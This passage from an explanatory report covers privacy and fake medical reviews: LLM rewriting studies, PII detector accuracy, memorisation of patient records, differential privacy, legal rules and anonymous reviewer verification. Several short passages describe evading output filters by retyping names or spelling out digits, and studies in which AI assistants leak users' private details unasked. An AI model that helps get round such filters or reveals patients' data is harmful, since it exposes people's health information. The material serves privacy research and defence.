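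The wording of the instructions made a large difference. When the researchers asked GPT-4 only for a sensitivity score and a redacted version, it often overlooked complaints such as knee pain and sometimes changed the meaning of a review. A worked example helped somewhat. The researchers then asked it to list the sensitive information before rewriting, but it still gave one review about shoulder pain a sensitivity score of zero in all ten attempts.

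The final prompt added a definition of health-sensitive information, covering medical conditions, treatments and personal health experiences. The model had to identify such information about the reviewer, rewrite the review in the reviewer's voice, and rate both versions from 0 to 10 for sensitivity and for informativeness. The researchers ran the prompt ten times on each review. Four study co-authors with experience in privacy research also rated the texts on the same scales, with two people rating each text.

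| Average score out of 10 | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, rated by people | 5.59 | 3.09 |
| Sensitivity, rated by the model | 4.66 | 0.58 |
| Informativeness, rated by people | 7.42 | 7.10 |
| Informativeness, rated by the model | 7.77 | 7.63 |

Human ratings showed that rewriting reduced sensitivity by about 45% and informativeness by only 4%. This is a good trade-off, although the loss of informativeness was statistically significant. The model's ratings of its own work were much more favourable, showing an 88% fall in sensitivity. A company that used the same model to write the sanitised review and certify it as safe would therefore overestimate its safety.

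Two of the rewrites illustrate these averages. One reviewer had taken turmeric "since my first cancer battle over ten years ago", which the rewrite changed to "for quite some time now". It kept the comments about swallowing the capsules and the price. Another reviewer mentioned arthritis in the hands and shoulder and an operation two years earlier. That rewrite used the phrase "joint discomfort", which still reveals a health problem but not which one.

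A supplement review can still be useful without the diagnosis, because buyers also care about price, side effects and whether the capsules are easy to swallow. But someone choosing a dermatologist may care mostly about whether the clinic has treated their disease, so the 4% loss is probably an underestimate for clinics. The prompt also asked only about the reviewer's own health, and the model's scores were unstable for a review about a husband's knee. A parent's review of a child's treatment could cause the same problem.

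The follow-up study, *Applying Large Language Models to Sanitize Self-Disclosure in User-Generated Content* (Alfieri, Scoccia and colleagues, 2025), used posts from the health forum patient.info, Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. Other researchers had already collected human ratings of how much each post disclosed, from 0 for nothing about health to 5 for a specific illness, drug or operation. GPT-4o rated 6,000 of the posts on the same scale. For three-quarters of them, its score was within one point of the human score. It did worse on posts that only hinted at a medical problem, where the average gap was 1.37 points.

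GPT-4o then rewrote 360 posts, and the researchers measured how much of the meaning remained. For one measure, a program turned each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings got similar lists. Cosine similarity compares the two lists and gives 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.578. Three people also compared each post with its rewrite, and their ratings averaged 0.638 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, slightly above the point the researchers described as a "general but clear similarity".

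Some rewrites preserved very little. In one, a post about nausea and weight loss became a report of "some discomfort" that had been "challenging for my routine", and the two versions had a similarity score of 0.333. Nobody on a health forum could offer useful advice based on the rewrite. Its vagueness also makes the post safer, so a low similarity score can mean both good privacy and a useless text.

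The second study's evidence on privacy is weaker than the first's. Sensitivity scores fell greatly after rewriting, but the model assigned those scores. The researchers justified this by showing that the model agreed with people on original posts, but the problem in the first study was with rewritten ones. They also warned against using ChatGPT to sanitise text, because the user would first have to send it the private details. They preferred a browser extension that runs on the user's device.

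Both studies used models from 2024, and newer models may well be better at blurring details. Neither study included fake reviews. Their results suggest that a filter could help an honest patient who wants to say less, but would make many honest posts vaguer if applied to everyone.

### How many details detectors miss

Researchers describe a detector's errors by its recall, the share of real personal details it finds, and its precision, the share of its flags that are correct. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high.

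Privacy Filter's scores depend heavily on the kind of text. On a general test of synthetic documents, OpenAI measured a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.94. On SPY, a set of synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, recall fell to 0.795 and precision to 0.414. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the filter separately on the medical part of SPY and got a recall of 0.818 and a precision of 0.324, so about two flags in three were wrong. Names were among the details the filter handled worst. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, did much better. Its recall was 0.949, and its F1 of 0.702 implies a precision of about 0.56.

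The low precision is partly due to how SPY is labeled. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports only recall on SPY because the test labels only the author's own details, so a detector loses precision when it flags the doctor's name. This makes the test unfair as a general measure, but it suits reviews fairly well. A review of a dermatologist is not much use without the dermatologist's name, so a filter that removes it has made a mistake.

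Training on similar text can reduce these errors. When OpenAI trained Privacy Filter further on a tenth of SPY's training examples, both precision and recall rose to about 0.96. But those examples came from the same synthetic source as the test, and real reviews are likely to be messier. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026), which introduces a competing detector, reports a recall of 0.681 for that detector on medical text. Its figures for Privacy Filter, between 0.640 and 0.671 across medical and legal text, are noticeably lower than the other two measurements.

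*REDACT* covers 25 languages and gives separate results for the most sensitive details, which include health, religion and criminal offences. Vats and colleagues ran five detectors on a sample of 1,000 records.

| Detector | Recall on the most sensitive details | F1 on all details |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (patterns and a name-finding model) | 0.07 | 0.195 |
| GLiNER (small detection model) | 0.42 | 0.320 |
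| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.57 | 0.512 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.74 | 0.597 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.636 |

Large language models are clearly better at detecting sensitive details. Presidio, a widely used free tool, misses nearly all the details that matter most in a medical review. Even the best detector missed almost a quarter of the sensitive details. The researchers warn that the results may overstate how well the language models perform, because synthetic text often states a diagnosis plainly.

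Detectors for official numbers are often better, but not reliably so. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) describes a test of four common tools on 1,773 documents annotated by hand. Presidio found 97% of the documents with US Social Security numbers and Google's tool 93%, while Amazon's found 77% and Microsoft's 70%. The researchers recorded eleven types of sensitive information, seven of which none of the tools could detect.

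Some of the remaining errors are particularly relevant to reviews. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) finds that models often miss private information in ambiguous contexts, such as when a person's name looks like the name of something else. In OpenAI's tests, Privacy Filter found 89% of private dates when an explanation such as "my date of birth is" came before the date, but 50% when it came after. People writing reviews usually mention dates in passing. Dates also made up 44.5% of Privacy Filter's false alarms in a small test in the paper on replacing details with fakes.

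None of these tests used clinic reviews, so the error rate for the Larkfield drafts is unknown. The error rate also depends on whether the detector is used to block drafts or to delete details from them. Suppose a draft contains three identifying details and a detector has a 95% chance of finding each, independently of the others. It will almost certainly find at least one, which is enough to block the draft. Making the draft safe by deletion requires finding all three, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%.

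### What moving the threshold does

A detector usually produces a score, and its operator chooses the threshold above which a draft is flagged. A hypothetical example shows why this choice is difficult. A service produces 100,000 review drafts, of which 2,000 (2%) expose a real person. Its filter flags 95% of those drafts (its recall) and 3% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate).

The filter catches 1,900 of the 2,000 dangerous drafts. It also flags 3% of the 98,000 harmless ones, which is 2,940. Only about 39% of the 4,840 flags are correct, because there are so many more harmless drafts than dangerous ones.

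Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous drafts but flags more harmless ones. The rates in the first and last rows below are also hypothetical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Caught | Missed | Harmless drafts flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 99% | 10% | 1,980 | 20 | 9,800 | 17% |
| Original | 95% | 3% | 1,900 | 100 | 2,940 | 39% |
| Higher | 80% | 0.5% | 1,600 | 400 | 490 | 77% |

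The best threshold depends on what the filter does with a flagged draft. If it blocks the draft, the lower threshold would stop 9,800 people from getting a harmless review. Most of them would hardly notice if it only changed "14 March" to "the spring". A provider could therefore make details less specific at a low threshold and block a draft only when the score is very high.

The share of drafts that expose someone matters as much as the threshold. If only 0.2% did, the original filter would catch 190 of those drafts but also flag 2,994 harmless ones, so only 6% of its flags would be correct. Most people who ask for help with a review probably don't have anyone else's medical records, so this lower rate may be closer to the truth.

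In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Cisco engineers Hsu and Berlin (2026) measured how many personal details detectors still find when set to raise very few false alarms. They adjusted several detectors so that each wrongly flagged a given type of detail in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At that setting, their own detector found between 85% and nearly 100% of the details in two test sets, depending on the type. A detector from Nvidia found 98% of Social Security numbers in one test set but only 49% in the other.

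These results cover only structured details such as phone, card and tax numbers, which are easier to define than a revealing medical history. Even so, people disagreed about what to count. Hsu and Berlin relabelled both test sets under stricter definitions because the original labels sometimes treated a string of characters as a passport number when nothing in the sentence suggested one. In one set, the same output from their detector had a recall for Social Security numbers of 24% under the original labels and 92% under the new ones.

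A filter can't catch information it never receives, whatever its threshold. The manager posted the copied chart under Martin Birkett's name, and could type that name into the review site after the model had finished. The draft would describe only an anonymous patient with a common skin disease, so the filter would let it through. The manager could also restore details that the filter had removed, since the chart is still open on the office computer.

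Someone who doesn't want to retype anything can try to disguise the details. When OpenAI tested Privacy Filter on private numbers with the digits spelled out as words, the filter found 67% of them, and unusual spacing reduced recall to 63%. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave the filter out, so they don't need to disguise anything.

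## The case for keeping patient records away from the model

A model can't reveal a real patient's record if it never received it. Refusal training and output filters have to work on every request, and a manager can reword a request or retype a name to try to get past them. If Martin Birkett's chart never leaves the clinic's record system, a model can produce his injection dates only by a lucky guess, however the request is worded. This holds for open-weight models as well as hosted ones. Keeping records away from the model also barely restricts ordinary writers, since an honest patient can still describe his own psoriasis.

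A patient record can reach a model in two ways. A developer or hospital can include it in the training data, or someone asking for a review can paste it into the prompt or connect the model to a system that holds it. Researchers have developed much stronger protections for training data than for prompts.

### What a model keeps from its training data

Hospitals have good reasons to train models on patient records. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned, or further trained, a version of Llama 3 on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. Afterward, the model's first guess at a patient's diagnosis was right 54.8% of the time, up from 48.6%.

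The model had also memorised parts of the records. The researchers gave it passages from them and checked whether its continuation matched the original for 30 words or word fragments in a row. It matched 2.3% of the time when the passages were 50 words or fragments long, and 28.2% of the time when they were 500 long. Some of the matches were probably standard hospital phrasing, because the rate for the longer passages was already 7.2% before the model was trained on any of the records.

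In 10,000 outputs, the model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information. These included 2,212 dates and ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The study's example of a name is a doctor's signature on a report, so the 901 names probably include staff as well as patients.

Shorter training would not have avoided the problem. In a second model trained on the same records, memorisation had risen sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Memorisation can also survive later training. A third model retained up to 87% of the passages it had memorised from medical texts after the researchers trained it further on exam questions.

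A detail is much easier to recover from a model if it is repeated in the fine-tuning data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, repeating each between one and 50 times. They then prompted the models with the text that came just before each detail. The models reproduced few of the details that appeared once. Gemma 2 reproduced 47% of those that appeared five times and 88% of those that appeared ten times. Gemma 3 reproduced only 8% of those that appeared 20 times, but 62% of those that appeared 50 times. Training Gemma 2 on the same 50 details at different levels of repetition confirmed that the repetition itself was responsible.

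Medical records are repetitive. If a patient has injected adalimumab for years, dozens of notes may contain the same name, drug and phone number. Noor and colleagues tested only contact details and small models, but Li and colleagues found that memorisation increases with model size.

In both experiments, the researchers already had the text surrounding the missing detail. Larkfield's manager would ask for a review by a happy patient without supplying any such text, so a memorised record seems unlikely to surface by accident, though it could. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) recovered email addresses from fine-tuned models by prompting them with 25,000 short snippets of ordinary web text.

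### Removing personal details and duplicates

Li and colleagues' results suggest that automatically removing personal details before training would not have been enough to protect patients. They deliberately left the details in to measure how much the model would memorise. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the original records, they found 30 pieces of protected health information that their detection tool had missed. They also found 98 sensitive details outside the usual definitions of such information, including histories of alcohol abuse, family relationships and treatments. An output filter can miss such details too, but its operator can improve it quickly, whereas a detail is much harder to remove once the model has been trained on it.

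Removing one person's data can expose someone else's. When Borkar and colleagues removed some email addresses from the training data and trained again, the models reproduced addresses that they had not reproduced before. Adding new addresses could also make others easier to extract, by a factor of up to about 7.5.

Shared names explain part of this. The researchers studied 177 addresses that a model began to reproduce only after further training on other text. When they removed the later passages containing the same names and repeated that part of the training, all but ten of the addresses stopped appearing. So if Birkett asks a developer to delete his record and retrain the model, the developer should check what the new model reveals about other people.

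Developers can also remove repeated passages. *Merlin* (2026) cites research in which deleting exact repeats reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold. This will probably work less well on medical notes, because staff often copy the previous note and change a few lines. Other research cited in the paper found that near-duplicates contribute about 80% as much to memorisation as exact repeats. Even after thorough removal of repeats, Birkett's name would still appear in every remaining note.

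### Limiting what one record can change

These methods work only if the developer finds the dangerous text. Differential privacy instead limits the influence of every record, whatever it contains. Let D be a set of training records, and let D′ be the same set without one of them, such as Birkett's. Training involves random choices, so the same data can produce slightly different models. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

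Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

and the same is true with D and D′ swapped.

For example, S could contain every model that completes "Martin Birkett injects" with "adalimumab". The left side is the probability that training with Birkett's record produces such a model. The right side caps that probability at a multiple of what it would have been without his record. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives a lower multiple and more privacy. The δ (delta) term is a very small allowance for unlikely outcomes that break the limit.

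When ε = 1, the multiple is about 2.72. If training without Birkett's record has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a model that names his drug, training with it has at most a 2.72 in 1,000 chance, plus δ. The same multiple limits what an outsider can learn by studying the model. Someone who starts out 50% sure that the record was in the data can become at most 73% sure.

| ε | Multiple (e^ε) | Greatest possible certainty, starting from 50% |
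|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% |

(The last column ignores δ.)

Developers usually achieve differential privacy by changing how a model learns from each example. In ordinary training, every example changes the model's internal numbers, and an unusual record can change them a lot. Private training limits the size of each example's change, sums the changes from a large batch, and then adds enough random noise to hide any single example's contribution.

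The cap alone is not reliable. When Noor and colleagues used it without noise, it reduced extraction from two of their models, but Gemma 3 reproduced 83% of the details that appeared 50 times, compared with 62% under ordinary training. When they added noise to reach ε = 5, the four models reproduced none of the planted details in 9,600 attempts.

This result is far better than the mathematical guarantee. A multiple of 148 is already loose, and the definition protects only one record at a time. If ten records mention Birkett, the multiple for all of them together is e^(10ε), or about 22,000 even at ε = 1. A hospital can avoid this by treating everything about one patient as a single record, but it then has to add more noise or use more data. Otherwise, the main reassurance is that attempts at extraction failed, and Noor and colleagues warn that better attacks might succeed.

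### The cost of private training

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) introduced a one-billion-parameter model that Google trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), states a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 words or word fragments. The team prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation.

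The model was much weaker than an ordinary one of the same size. It answered 11% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, and chose the sensible ending to a short description 39% of the time, compared with 61%. Sinha and McKenna say it performs about as well overall as non-private models from five years earlier. They also point out that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many training passages. This is useful for facts like the capital of France, but it means the model could also learn private details about a patient whose long medical history appears in many passages.

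VaultGemma's privacy guarantee doesn't cover anything a clinic adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned it in the ordinary way, it reproduced 46% of the details that appeared 50 times in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning it privately prevented this but made it almost useless on one of their tests, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, where guessing is right about 33% of the time.

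| Model | Repetitions at which it first reproduced half the details | Accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning | Accuracy after private fine-tuning (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 79% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 87% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 75% | 58% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Not reached by 50 | 54% | 32% |

Private training can also lead a model to make up more facts. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. On AI topics, an automatic checker judged 37.7% of the claims correct after ordinary training, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. The differences were smaller on science topics. Human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles.

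The researchers attribute this partly to the noise, which spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones. For Larkfield, private training might therefore protect Martin Birkett while making a false diagnosis for Joan Pell slightly more likely.

Companies can also use differential privacy to generate artificial reviews that resemble real ones, and might then train other software on them without handling customers' own words. In *Optimal Domain-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), researchers trained a program on artificial Yelp reviews to recognise what kind of business a review was about. Its accuracy was 72.1% when an existing method generated the reviews without privacy protection. With the new private method, it was 71.0% at ε = 1, 71.6% at ε = 2 and 72.4% at ε = 4.

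Privacy seems to lower the score very little on this test, but the test barely measures how well the reviews read. A program can recognise a restaurant review from a few words such as "waiter" and "menu". In *InvisibleInk*, Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025) criticise this kind of test for that reason. One older method in their comparison produced artificial reviews that averaged no more than 30 words or word fragments. A program trained on them still identified the type of business 57% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten types.

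One method protects private texts while a model is using them as examples. For each word, the model makes a separate prediction using each private text, and one more using none of them. The method limits how far any private text can shift the prediction, averages the results and picks a word.

Vinod and colleagues tried this on hospital discharge summaries and used an automatic score to measure how closely the generated summaries resembled real ones overall. At ε = 10, the score was about 71 to 74 out of 100, compared with 68.6 for summaries that the model wrote without seeing any patient records. So the private records improved the text only a little, even with a very loose privacy guarantee. The method also needed several times as much computing as ordinary generation.

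### Records that arrive with the prompt

Protections for training data don't apply to a chart that someone pastes into a prompt. Differential privacy limits only the influence of records in the training set D, which doesn't include the pasted chart, so the model can still copy Birkett's injection dates.

The method in *InvisibleInk* protects text in a prompt by blending many people's records. A manager who wants Birkett's story would therefore get a vague average of several patients and would probably switch to an ordinary chatbot.

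In *MedPriv-Bench*, Guan, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested protections for a single patient's notes. They added sensitive facts to published case reports, such as that a patient was living in a car, and asked medical questions that those facts would help to answer. One medical model had a leakage rate of 72.8%, and its answers scored 3.87 out of 5 for usefulness. Adding differentially private noise to its choice of words reduced leakage to 20.5% but lowered usefulness to 3.03. Training the model on examples of discreet answers reduced leakage less, to 38.9%, but raised usefulness to 4.25. So when a doctor needs a good answer about one patient, training a model to be discreet may be more practical than adding noise, although that training wouldn't stop a manager who asks for the details outright.

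Withholding the information is more effective but makes the model less helpful. *HEAMS* (2026) uses 729 tasks to compare ways of giving an assistant access to a user's personal details. Each task has some details that belong in the answer and others that don't.

| What the assistant could use | Inappropriate details revealed | Helpful answers | Helpful answers with no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored details | 1.2% | 33.9% | 33.2% |
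| All details, in the prompt | 50.8% | 94.7% | 29.1% |
| Details retrieved only when necessary | 16.7% | 70.1% | 46.0% |

Selective retrieval produced the most answers that were both helpful and safe, but it still revealed a sixth of the details that should have stayed private.

A clinic can apply the same principle to its staff. Whoever writes Larkfield's advertising doesn't need to open patients' charts. The clinic can restrict access by job, log who opens each chart and block chatbots on the computers that display charts. HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, which limits many uses and disclosures of patient information to what the purpose requires, encourages such restrictions.

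These measures can stop an employee but are much weaker against the person in charge, who could authorise their own access to any chart. At Allure Esthetic, a Seattle plastic surgery provider, the Washington State Attorney General's Office found evidence that the owner, Dr Javad Sajan, had emailed fake reviews to a foreign contractor and paid for them to appear online.

Assistants that can read a user's email, calendar and files can also reveal a patient's details by accident. A receptionist might ask for a cheerful post about the clinic's week and get one that mentions a patient's appointment. Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, tested 15 models on 117 everyday tasks in which the user's apps contained both information to share and information to withhold. Twelve of the models leaked information in more than half of the tasks.

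The researchers selected tasks that tended to cause leaks, so the rates in normal use are probably lower, and the differences between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 14% of tasks and included all the required information in 81%. Gemini 3.1 Pro included all the required information in 97% of tasks but leaked in 98%. Simple countermeasures reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and also improved task performance, so at least part of this problem seems fixable.

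Some assistants also store details from earlier conversations. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites an analysis of 80 ChatGPT users, 35% of whom had health information in the assistant's saved memory. The system had created 96% of all the saved entries without the user asking. If Larkfield's manager had used the same account to write a letter about Birkett's treatment, the details might still be saved months later. Ordinary fine-tuning can make this worse. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how a model fine-tuned to be more helpful may reveal private facts from its memory unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

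A clinic can reduce these risks through its contract with the model's provider. HIPAA requires a clinic to have a contract before it shares patient records with an outside company that works for it, and the contract must limit what the company does with them. It can also prohibit the provider from training on the records and set a date for deleting them. If the manager pastes Birkett's chart into a personal chatbot account without such a contract, the clinic has probably broken the law before anyone posts a review. But a contract doesn't prevent the manager from copying the finished review to a public website.

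### What health privacy law forbids

HIPAA applies to health insurers, to healthcare providers who bill or exchange certain other information electronically, and to their contractors. It does not usually apply to patients, their relatives, review sites or chatbots that the public uses directly. A cosmetic clinic that never deals with insurers may also fall outside it.

A clinic covered by HIPAA cannot use an identifiable patient's details in advertising without written authorisation. Posting Birkett's chart as a review would therefore be illegal even if every word were true.

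The same law severely limits what a clinic can say in reply to a review. Medical Economics' *Patients trust fake physician reviews more than real ones, study finds* (2026) quotes Michael Pelagalli, a lawyer who handles online reputation cases. He explains that a practice can't confirm that a reviewer was a patient, even when the reviewer has said so under their own name. A restaurant accused of bad service can post security footage, but a doctor can do little more than invite the reviewer to call the office. These limits also make it hard for a clinic to publicly expose a fake negative review.

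Penalties for breaking this rule have been fairly small. The North Carolina dental practice that named a patient in its reply received the full $50,000 penalty, which regulators announced in 2022, and the New Jersey psychiatry practice paid $30,000. In 2019, a Dallas dental practice paid $10,000 after it disclosed a patient's last name, treatment plan, insurance and costs in reply to a Yelp review. A campaign called the RESPOND Act seeks to let doctors reply in proportion to what a patient has already made public, but no member of Congress has introduced a bill.

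Since HIPAA allows disclosure with a patient's authorisation, a clinic may try to get one in advance. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General said the clinic Allure had more than 10,000 patients sign agreements not to post negative reviews, which it defined as those below four stars. Many learned of the requirement only after paying a nonrefundable $100 consultation fee. Between 2017 and 2019, some also had to let the clinic answer a negative review "with my personal health information". Patients who later accepted money or free services to remove a review had to sign a second agreement, with a $250,000 penalty for posting another.

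In April 2024, a federal judge ruled that the first set of agreements violated the Consumer Review Fairness Act, a US law that protects honest reviews. The state had also argued that the privacy waiver violated HIPAA, but Allure settled before the trial, so the court never decided that question. About $1.5 million of the $5 million settlement went to some 21,000 people, who received $50 or $120 each. Allure also had to release patients from the agreements, and the state can demand proof of compliance for ten years. The settlement was a hundred times the largest of the three penalties for replies to reviews, but it covered far more misconduct.

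Genuine reviews can also expose patients. Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic record systems to doctors, began emailing the doctors' patients in April 2012 to ask about recent visits. The emails appeared to come from the doctors and said the answers would help improve the service. A year later, the company published about 613,000 of the responses as reviews. Hundreds contained sensitive information, according to Mintz's *Practice Fusion and FTC Settle Complaint Over Deceptive Statements*. In examples from the FTC, one patient asked about the dose of "my Xanax prescription" and a parent wrote that a depressed child had talked of wishing she were dead.

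Patients had formally agreed to let Practice Fusion publish their reviews by accepting a required authorisation that mentioned publication. Small grey text warned them not to include personal information. The company had pre-ticked a box marked "Keep this review anonymous", but this hid only the reviewer's first name. The FTC still charged the company with deception, because patients reasonably thought they were writing to their doctors. A 20-year settlement in 2016 required Practice Fusion to take the reviews down. Before publishing anyone's information, it also had to tell them clearly, outside any privacy policy, and get their express consent.

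Keeping patient records away from the model would have made no difference in this case, because the patients wrote these details themselves. Once such reviews are online, they can also reach a model through training or web search.

Some US states have passed laws to protect health information that HIPAA doesn't cover. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers businesses that collect, share or sell information linking a person to a diagnosis, medication or other aspect of their health. In *The Pixel Problem*, the lawyers Elliott and Watkins (2026) explain that the act applies to information such as treatment inquiries, patient photographs and booking details. A business needs one consent to collect such data and a separate one to share it. Both patients and the state can sue, and a court can award up to $25,000 per violation in increased damages. The law excludes information that HIPAA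 already protects, so it would matter most if Larkfield were a cosmetic clinic outside HIPAA.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations of all kinds and bans the use of identifiable health data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Even a brief mention of someone's health can count as health data. In 2003, under an earlier version of the law, the EU's highest court decided that a web page contained health data because it mentioned a woman's injured foot.

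The three laws overlap on real records but differ on false statements about real people.

| Review | HIPAA | Washington's law | GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin Birkett's real chart | Forbidden without his authorisation, if the clinic is covered | Requires his consent, if HIPAA doesn't already protect the chart | Forbidden without explicit consent or another exception |
| Joan Pell's false diagnosis | Probably not covered | Unclear | Probably covered |
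| Invented patient | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Joan Pell was never a patient at Larkfield, and the clinic disclosed nothing it had learned about her. HIPAA therefore seems a poor fit, and she would probably have a better chance suing for defamation. Washington's law covers health information that a business infers from other data, and inferences are sometimes wrong. But the model didn't infer her rosacea from anything, so a court would have to interpret the law quite broadly to help her.

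The GDPR gives her a stronger claim. It requires personal data to be accurate and entitles people to have errors corrected, which would make little sense if false statements didn't count as personal data. She could ask the clinic, and perhaps the review site, to correct or erase the diagnosis.

An invented patient has no privacy rights under any of these laws, unless the details happen to identify a real person. A lawyer challenging that review in the United States would have to rely on consumer protection law, including the federal rule against fake reviews.

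## The case for verifying reviewers instead of restricting models

A fake review by an invented patient breaks no privacy law because it describes no real patient. A model asked to write such a review can't check whether a visit took place. A clinic, booking service or payment company usually has a record of a real visit, so a review platform could ask reviewers for evidence of the visit before publishing their reviews.

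A review with no clinic visit behind it would fail this check whether the manager typed it by hand, copied it from a chatbot or generated it with an altered open-weight model. Honest patients could still write whatever they liked, using any software.

The check would stop most of the Larkfield fakes. The generic fake and the invented patient's review don't correspond to any appointment, and Joan Pell has never been to the clinic. The review using the copied chart is harder to stop because Martin Birkett was a patient, so whether the check works depends on who controls the proof of his visit.

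Some clinics already check hostile reviews this way. The lawyer Michael Pelagalli told Medical Economics that practices have got reviews removed by telling the platform that the reviewer's name matched no patient, relative or visit. Reporting the review a couple of times a week from more than one account works best, since platforms have no deadline for acting. One of his clients, a family doctor, woke up to dozens of fake reviews on several sites, and subpoenas traced them to another family doctor in the next county. But a clinic has no reason to report fake praise of itself, so platforms would have to check positive reviews themselves.

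### Shukla's proposals

Aishwarya Deep Shukla, who led the Simon Fraser study, wants platforms to link reviews to appointments and authenticate reviewers. He also told SFU News that platforms should moderate reviews more strictly and redesign their review forms.

Shukla and Goh (2024), in *Fighting fake reviews*, develop the idea of authenticated but anonymous reviewers. They propose digital identity verification, which uses various kinds of digital information to confirm who a user is. They argue that the measures platforms such as Yelp and Amazon had taken were largely ineffective and sometimes made the problem worse.

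An identity check alone would mainly stop Larkfield's manager from posing as forty different patients. The manager has real documents and could still pass the check under their own name. Linking reviews to appointments deals with this by blocking reviews from people who were never patients.

Platforms could instead require reviewers to show their names. According to Penn State, this can make reviewers more credible, but it raises privacy concerns and may lead people to give higher ratings than they would anonymously. Researchers there found that platforms don't need to reveal identities if they use four other practices, including monitoring reviews and awarding credibility badges. For a psychiatry clinic, anonymity seems essential, because many patients would rather not review it than do so by name.

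Moderators often look for suspicious behaviour, such as a burst of reviews from one internet address. Shukla's 2019 doctoral dissertation, *Online Doctor Reviews*, explains why this is difficult in medicine. Doctors on the site RateMDs had an average of 3.2 ratings each, and about half had only one, while the average restaurant on Yelp had well over 40. A single fake can therefore change a doctor's reputation without forming a pattern that moderators could detect.

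Better forms could reduce the conflict between privacy and usefulness. Patients reviewing a clinic could answer set questions about how long they waited, whether the doctor explained the risks and whether the treatment helped. They could also tick a box for "long-term skin condition", with the site publishing only totals, and only after at least 20 patients had ticked it. A reader with psoriasis might then learn that 34 of 40 such patients had improved, which would be more informative than one person's story and wouldn't reveal anyone's diagnosis. But the site would still have to verify the patients, because otherwise the clinic could fill in the forms itself.

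### Proving a visit without naming the patient

A one-time code could connect a review to an appointment without telling the platform who attended. In the simplest version, a booking service creates a long random code after each appointment and texts it to the patient. It also gives the platform a list of valid codes for the clinic, without names. The patient submits the code with the review, and the platform checks it, publishes the review and cancels the code.

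This also avoids a conflict with HIPAA, because the patient delivers the proof and the platform never has to ask the clinic about him.

The booking service still knows which code it sent to whom. If Larkfield ran the service, the manager could match a critical review to a chart. A blind signature prevents this by letting the issuer sign a token without seeing it. The issuer publishes two numbers, N and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by N, and the issuer chooses the numbers so that raising a value to the power d and then to the power e returns the original value.

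The patient's phone picks a random token t and a random disguise r, then sends the issuer t × r^e. After confirming the appointment, the issuer raises this to the power d and sends back t^d × r. The phone divides by r, which leaves t^d, the issuer's signature on the token. The platform raises the signature to the power e and checks that the result is t.

For example, let N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the phone picks t = 4 and r = 2. It sends the issuer 4 × 2³ = 32. The issuer calculates 32⁷, divides it by 33 and returns the remainder, which is also 32. The phone divides this by 2 to get the signature, 16. The platform calculates 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This matches t, so the signature is valid. The issuer has seen only the number 32, so it can't recognise the token or the signature when the review appears. Real systems use numbers hundreds of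 digits long so that nobody can work out d.

A clinic might still guess who wrote a review from its timing, especially if it saw only one patient that day. The platform could make this harder by publishing reviews in monthly batches. But no token can hide what the patient writes, so a patient who mentions a rare disease may still identify himself.

### How clinic staff could abuse the invitations

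A valid token proves only that the issuer signed it. If Larkfield issues its own tokens, the manager can sign as many as he likes. If an outside booking service issues them, he could book sham appointments for friends, or replace Birkett's phone number with the office's so that the invitation arrives at the front desk. The copied chart would then appear with a "verified patient" label, which would probably make readers trust it more.

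Clinic staff have already exploited an invitation system. The Indian platform described in Shukla's dissertation emailed or texted patients a link to review their appointments, and it also accepted reviews from people who had not booked through the site. Security flaws in some of these channels let people post a review of any doctor on a patient's behalf, and the platform's administrators didn't notice for almost a year.

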